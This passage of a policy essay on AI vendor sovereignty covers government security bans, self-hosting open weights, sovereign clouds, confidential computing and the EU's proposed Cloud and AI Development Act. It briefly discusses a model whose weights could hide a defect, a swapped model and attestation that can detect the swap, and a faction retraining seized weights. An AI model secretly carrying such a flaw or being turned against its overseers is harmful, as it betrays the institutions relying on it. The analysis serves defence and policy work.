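Published evidence is a weaker test of a government's security claims than it seems. Governments have good reasons to protect their sources, and a case based on a vendor's exposure to foreign law needs no evidence of wrongdoing. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's proceeding against Kaspersky from 2021 to 2024 was careful, with a subpoena, two meetings and a written reply from the company, but the Bureau still kept its detailed answers to Kaspersky's arguments in a confidential appendix. A more useful test is to make a government publish its reasoning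 and then check whether it treats similar vendors alike. For example, if it removes a French checker from the defence ministry because of French law but lets another French company run the army's payroll, French law is probably not its real concern.

Courts can look at secret evidence in private and compare the official reason for a ban with its timing, but they tend to defer to the government on security. After the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's products in 2017, Congress wrote a ban into law, and the company sued. In 2018 the federal appeals court in Washington called the ban "prophylactic, not punitive", as Courthouse News reports. Judge David Tatel weighed the "not insignificant probability" of a breach against the harm it could do, and compared the ban to a customer taking its business elsewhere. He left open the possibility that Congress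 could go far enough in branding a company disloyal for it to count as punishment. Judge Lin did find a punitive motive in the Anthropic case, but officials had publicized that motive on social media, and a more discreet faction would leave courts less evidence of it.

Requiring legislative approval to remove a vendor forces a faction to win a public vote. Congress had ample evidence that Kaspersky posed the most urgent potential threat, according to *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018, Justia). But a faction whose party holds a majority could win such a vote. Requiring the opposition's consent as well would make that harder, but the opposition could then keep a dangerous vendor in place for its own reasons.

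A rule about replacements might show more clearly than any of these whether a security objection is sincere. The law could let the government remove a foreign checker on security grounds only if an independent vendor from a different country takes over the same job. Officials who sincerely feared France could easily accept a Canadian or Korean checker, but a faction that wanted no checker would have to find a reason to reject each one. The executive should not choose the replacement, because it would pick the most obedient vendor.

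The rule would fail if no other vendor were good enough, which is a real possibility because few countries have capable developers. It would also fail if a government decided that all foreign AI was dangerous, as Lutnick's remark about DeepSeek implies. That position would pass the consistency test because it treats every foreign vendor alike. The legislature would then have to decide whether to accept a domestic checker that it had itself chosen and paid for, although the executive could still threaten the vendor's managers.

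## Which technical and legal arrangements reduce a foreign government's control?

A customer that relies on a foreign vendor can still limit what the vendor's home government can do through it. The table compares the available arrangements by whether that government can read the customer's data, stop the service, or change how the model behaves. It assumes that the government uses every power it has over the vendor.

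| Arrangement | Read the data? | Stop the service? | Change the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosted service | Yes | Yes, within hours | Yes |
| American company's sovereign cloud | Probably, with more difficulty | Yes, but more slowly | Yes, through updates |
| Hosted service with customer-held keys | Not stored files, but prompts in use | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted service with confidential computing | Only by defeating the chip's protection | Yes | Not easily without the customer noticing |
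| Closed model on an air-gapped system | No | Not directly | Only through new versions |
| Self-hosted open weights | No | No | Only through new versions |

### Running open weights at home

Self-hosting does best on the first two tests. The vendor never sees the prompts and cannot recall a copy that someone has downloaded.

Mistral Large 4 is fairly practical to self-host. It runs on eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, or on four GB300s in a compressed version (Cornelißen, *Mistral Large 4*, 2026), while Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3. Mistral's licence lets anyone run, change and retrain Large 4 for free, except that companies selling access to hosted models need a separate licence for any commercial use. A German ministry with its own machines can therefore run the model without depending on Mistral. If the ministry paid a German cloud company to host the model, that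 company would need Mistral's permission, and a French government that controlled Mistral could make it refuse or withdraw that permission. The model would still work, but the cloud company might stop offering it to avoid a lawsuit.

A ministry that hosts its own model will find it harder to do without the vendor's updates. Mistral has noticed that Large 4 could make it easier to attack other people's systems, and plans to tighten the safeguards over the coming months. Cornelißen points out that self-hosters get these improvements only if they install new versions. Each new version also gives a foreign government a chance to change the model's behaviour, so a ministry should test it before retiring the old one. *Sovereign AI* warns that foreign dependence can return through updates, further training on users' feedback and connections to outside services. For example, if a self-hosted model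 uses an American search service, an American company receives some information about what officials are working on.

Self-hosting also leaves the customer dependent on foreign chips and exposed to any hidden defect in the model's weights. Isolating the machine from outside networks can stop a compromised model from sending secrets abroad, but the model could still write flawed software or give bad advice.

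Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights locally, own enough computing power to run them, and regularly practise switching over from the hosted service. They estimate that building this capacity for government and essential services would cost a country with little AI capability tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Waiting until a crisis to download the weights would be risky. In July 2026, according to reports they cite, the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. American law could stop American websites from distributing Kimi K3, even though it would not normally stop a Danish ministry from running the model.

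### A Chinese model on French machines

In August 2026 Mistral announced that its platform would also offer a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, on the same infrastructure as its own models. Customers can choose to have their requests processed in Europe or the United States, though Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* allows for limited transfers to subcontractors outside the chosen region.

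Three governments have some control over this service. China's is weak because Z.ai doesn't run the service and can't recall the weights. The Chinese government could have influenced this model only before its release, though it could still influence a later version. The French government can order Mistral to disclose prompts or stop the service. The American government can get data that customers choose to process in the United States, and perhaps data that an American subcontractor handles. It can also restrict the supply of new chips.

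A customer who uses both Large 4 and GLM-5.2 through Mistral has models from two countries, so the same hidden flaw is unlikely to be in both. But a single French order could stop both. The customer could avoid this by downloading the weights. Mistral says most of its customers already run its models in their own data centres and cloud environments. Those who rent the cloud from an American company depend on an American host instead of a French one.

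### When the danger is at home

Self-hosting protects a country better against foreign rulers than against its own. A faction that takes over the government can use the police to seize the ministry's data centre. If the model's weights are there, engineers can retrain it to obey the new rulers, and the ministry's own chips might be enough to do so. If the model is hosted abroad, the faction could cancel the contract or block the connection, but it could not retrain the model without the vendor's help.

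Keeping copies of the model in several institutions would help. If a parliament, the courts and a few regional governments each ran their own copy, a faction attempting a coup would have to seize or retrain every copy. It would probably manage this in time, but perhaps not in the first days.

A government can also keep a copy abroad. In 2017, Estonia agreed with Luxembourg to set up a "data embassy" there, a data centre that holds backups of important state records and has legal protection similar to an embassy's. The backups would be valuable if a foreign army occupied Estonia. They would be much less useful if a faction took over the government in Tallinn, because the protection belongs to the Estonian state and the faction would be giving the state's orders. A parliament that wanted to keep a model beyond its own executive's reach would need a separate contract with a foreign host willing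 to ignore the executive's instructions.

### Sovereign clouds

Customers can't download the best American models, so many will want to use them through a vendor's cloud. American companies have responded to foreign worries with "sovereign clouds", which give people in the customer's region more control over operations. Chavez describes three approaches:

- **Amazon** runs a European Sovereign Cloud with separate governance. Its operators are EU residents, and Amazon plans to move to EU citizens only.
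- **Microsoft** has promised European oversight of its operations and a legal challenge to any order to suspend them. It also keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it has to stop service.
- **Google** offers clouds run by local partners and, for the strictest requirements, an air-gapped cloud, which has no connection to outside networks.

Chavez concludes that these arrangements can't stop a cutoff, because a sanctions order overrides the contract. They can still delay a cutoff and make it more visible, and a European partner may be able to contest it. For instance, if Amazon's managers in Seattle had to end service to a German ministry, they might need employees in Germany to carry out the order, and those employees could ask a German court what to do. But Amazon would still own the business and write its software.

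The partners could use the copy of Microsoft's code only if they had engineers who understood it and machines to run it on. American export controls, which can apply to American software abroad, might also restrict its use. The code that runs a cloud is separate from the weights of the AI models on it. Without those weights, the partners might restore a ministry's email and storage but not its AI.

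Air-gapping, which runs the model on machines with no connection to outside networks, is much stronger. The vendor cannot read prompts or switch off the model remotely, and staff bring in new software by hand after inspecting it. The Pentagon's version of Claude had similar protection against Anthropic. Foreign customers may find this arrangement hard to get, because the vendor would have to place its model, its most valuable property, on machines in another country, and the US government could require an export licence for the transfer.

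### Encryption and confidential computing

Encryption with customer-held keys protects data even if the vendor obeys a government order to hand it over. The customer encrypts its files and keeps the key in a device that the cloud company does not control, so the company can give the government only scrambled text. Some products let customers create their own key but leave a working copy with the cloud company, which could then decrypt the files.

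Encryption with customer-held keys stops protecting prompts when the model has to read them. Chavez notes that encryption also generally leaves metadata exposed, such as who used the service and when. Holding the keys doesn't prevent a cutoff. The customer might then be unable to download its files, so it needs a second copy elsewhere.

Confidential computing is meant to protect data while the model is running. It uses processors that keep a program's memory encrypted and decrypt it only inside a protected area, which the cloud company's administrators cannot read. The customer's computer first requests an attestation from the processor, which is a signed report identifying the software the processor has loaded. If the report matches the version the customer approved, the customer's computer sends the key that decrypts the prompts.

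Attestation also helps with the third test. If the vendor replaces the approved model, the report changes and the customer can stop sending data. The report doesn't show whether the approved model was harmless.

Chavez thinks confidential computing is getting closer to solving the problem for running models but does not yet fully solve it, especially for large-scale training. It also shifts trust to the chipmakers, and the main ones, Intel, AMD and Nvidia, are American. In October 2025 academic researchers showed that a device costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could extract keys used to sign attestations. The attack requires physical access, which the company that owns the data centre has. Confidential computing also does not prevent a cutoff, because that company can turn the machine off.

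### The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the European Commission proposed on 3 June 2026, would require public bodies to assess the risk of foreign control before they buy cloud services, and then choose a provider certified for the right level. The Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria for four levels. *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*, an analysis by the Irish law firm William Fry, gives the Commission's working assumptions about how much public-sector work would fall into each.

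| Level | Main conditions | Can an American-owned provider qualify? | Expected share of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A company established in the EU, with its equipment and customers' data there | Yes | About 70% |
| 2 | Staff in the EU as well, software audits, and measures to prevent foreign access and disruption | Perhaps, after separating its European business | About 20% |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, with staff who are EU citizens | Only if the Commission recognises the United States | No figure given |
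| 4 | No foreign control over the provider or the development of its software | No | About 1% |

If the shares are meant to add up, about 9 per cent is left for level 3.

Even at level 1, a foreign-controlled provider must guarantee that its home country does not require it to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws within 48 hours, so this condition would probably exclude Chinese cloud companies from all four levels.

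Level 2 is the hardest to interpret. An American-owned provider would have to show that it had prevented American access to customers' data and American disruption of the service. It would also have to show that its owners could not make it apply American sanctions, unless European or national law accepted them. Customer-held keys and confidential computing might satisfy an auditor about access, but it is hard to see what would do so about disruption, given how quickly Anthropic had to withdraw its models in June. William Fry nevertheless expects level 2 to stay open to the big American companies, while Chavez says the Act threatens to shut them out of the middle levels. Whether they qualify will depend on how strict the auditors are.

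For level 3, the Commission could recognise a foreign country that protects personal data adequately, cannot force providers to degrade or disrupt their services, and keeps its own market open to European cloud companies. The United States would fail the second condition. William Fry thinks the realistic way for American companies to qualify is a joint venture with a European partner, such as S3NS, a subsidiary of the French company Thales that works with Google. Such a venture would probably fail level 4 if Google still controlled its software development.

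The proposal is not yet law, and William Fry thinks adoption is unlikely before 2027. Members of the European Parliament presented a report on it on 11 November, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026), but Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text. Inside Global Tech, in *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), expects the levels to be one of the main points of dispute. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), last updated on 18 November, reports support from several European groups and complaints of discrimination, mostly from outside the EU.

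### Does ownership matter?

Chavez, who has led public policy work at Google and Microsoft, objects that ownership rules don't address European providers' dependence on American inputs such as chips and software. The proposal supports this objection, because the European Commission excludes hardware from the criteria, so a French provider that runs entirely on Nvidia chips could qualify for level 4.

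CMS also thinks the Act gives too much weight to who owns a provider and too little to who holds the keys, which staff have access, and how easily the customer can leave. CMS notes that the American, British, Australian and Singaporean cloud security assessment schemes do not exclude providers because of their nationality.

These are good arguments about access to data, where encryption can do more than a change of owner. They are weaker on cutoffs, because none of the controls that CMS recommends would let an American company ignore a lawful order to stop. Ownership also affects how soon a cutoff disrupts service. An American-owned provider might have to stop within hours, while a French-owned one could keep running its Nvidia chips for years after Washington blocked sales of new ones. The Act would therefore give customers more time to respond, even if it did not reduce the dependence on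 chips.

The rules do partly cover indirect influence. Auditors at levels 2 to 4 would look at shareholders' vetoes and at commercial and financial links that might sway a provider's decisions. If Mistral applied, they would have to consider Nvidia's shareholding and how much of Mistral's income came from Microsoft.

### Does buying European spread the risk?

The levels treat the EU as one place, so a Polish ministry that relied entirely on a French provider would meet the ownership test as easily as a French ministry. But a faction in Paris would have much more power over the provider than one in Warsaw. EU law and the other member states could put pressure on a French government that misused the provider, though probably not fast enough to keep the service running.

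The invented numbers from the earlier examples, a 0.2 chance that a faction captures a government and a 0.1 chance that each vendor fails for its own reasons, show the difference. If the Polish ministry uses two French vendors, the chance of losing both is:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.208, or about 0.21

With one French and one German vendor, each fails with a probability of 0.28, so the chance of losing both is:

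0.28 × 0.28 = 0.078, or about 0.08

Replacing the German vendor with an American one would give the same figure. Buying from European vendors therefore reduces American influence, but it spreads the risk only if the vendors come from different European countries.

European governments can spread their cloud contracts across countries because several member states have their own providers. But among European developers of general-purpose models, Mistral has no close rival. If every European government bought from Mistral to avoid US control, they would all depend on one company and on whoever governed France. They could reduce this risk by running Mistral's Large 4 on their own machines or in several countries' clouds, ideally alongside GLM-5.2 or another foreign open-weight model.

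The European Commission's proposal encourages public bodies to use several clouds or vendors to avoid being locked in to one provider, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026). Two French companies could serve that purpose as well as a French and a German one. To spread vendors across countries as well, lawmakers could require the most important systems to have a fallback from a different member state.

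### Promises by governments

Some countries would rather have a promise of continued access to American technology than replace it. The United Arab Emirates has come closest to getting such a promise. In 2024 Microsoft agreed on security terms with G42, an Emirati AI company, and the American and Emirati governments later set up a partnership with security standards, audits and joint oversight. The Trump administration promised the Emirates continued access to American chips as long as they kept to the terms. After a meeting in spring 2026, officials called the promise "ironclad". Chavez points out that it is neither a law nor a general pledge against cutoffs.

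Chavez proposes firmer rules for allies and trusted partners. The US government could cut one off only for listed reasons, such as evading sanctions, passing technology to banned users, stealing model weights or a serious security breach. It would have to name the law it was using and normally give notice and time to fix the problem. It would also have to try milder steps before a full cutoff, and essential services such as health care would keep running during one. For criminal investigations, American authorities would normally have to seek a foreign government's data from that government, not from its cloud provider.

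These terms could start in contracts under the American AI Exports Program, which gives diplomatic and financial support to selected exports. The contracts would also require companies to let customers hold their own encryption keys, and to give them access logs and a way to leave. Chavez wants Congress to put the limits into law later, because a president can revoke a promise overnight and keep the power it was meant to limit. President Trump, for example, revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office.

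Satellite navigation shows that some allies have little trust in such assurances. In 2000 the United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal, and in 2007 it promised to build future satellites without the ability to do so. Removing the ability is a stronger commitment than promising not to use it, but Europe still went ahead with its own system, Galileo. Woodward and Rogoyski think assurances about AI are even less credible, because private companies with their own legal obligations supply the service.

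A public promise still has some value because breaking it would damage Washington's reputation with other customers, which might deter an administration that wanted to sell them American AI. But a faction focused on keeping power would care less about future sales. It could also use the promise's exceptions, for instance by calling a minor jailbreak a serious security breach.

A statute would be harder to get around if it let vendors and foreign customers challenge a cutoff in an American court. An American company's managers would then have a legal reason to refuse the faction's order, and a judge could examine whether the claimed breach was real. Congress would have to write that right into the law, since it has exempted export control decisions from the usual judicial review.

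Promises between governments do little to protect people who fear their own government. If the United States guaranteed France access to American models, a faction that took over the French government could claim that access. The French parliament would need its own guarantee, which the United States might hesitate to give because it would look like taking sides in French politics.
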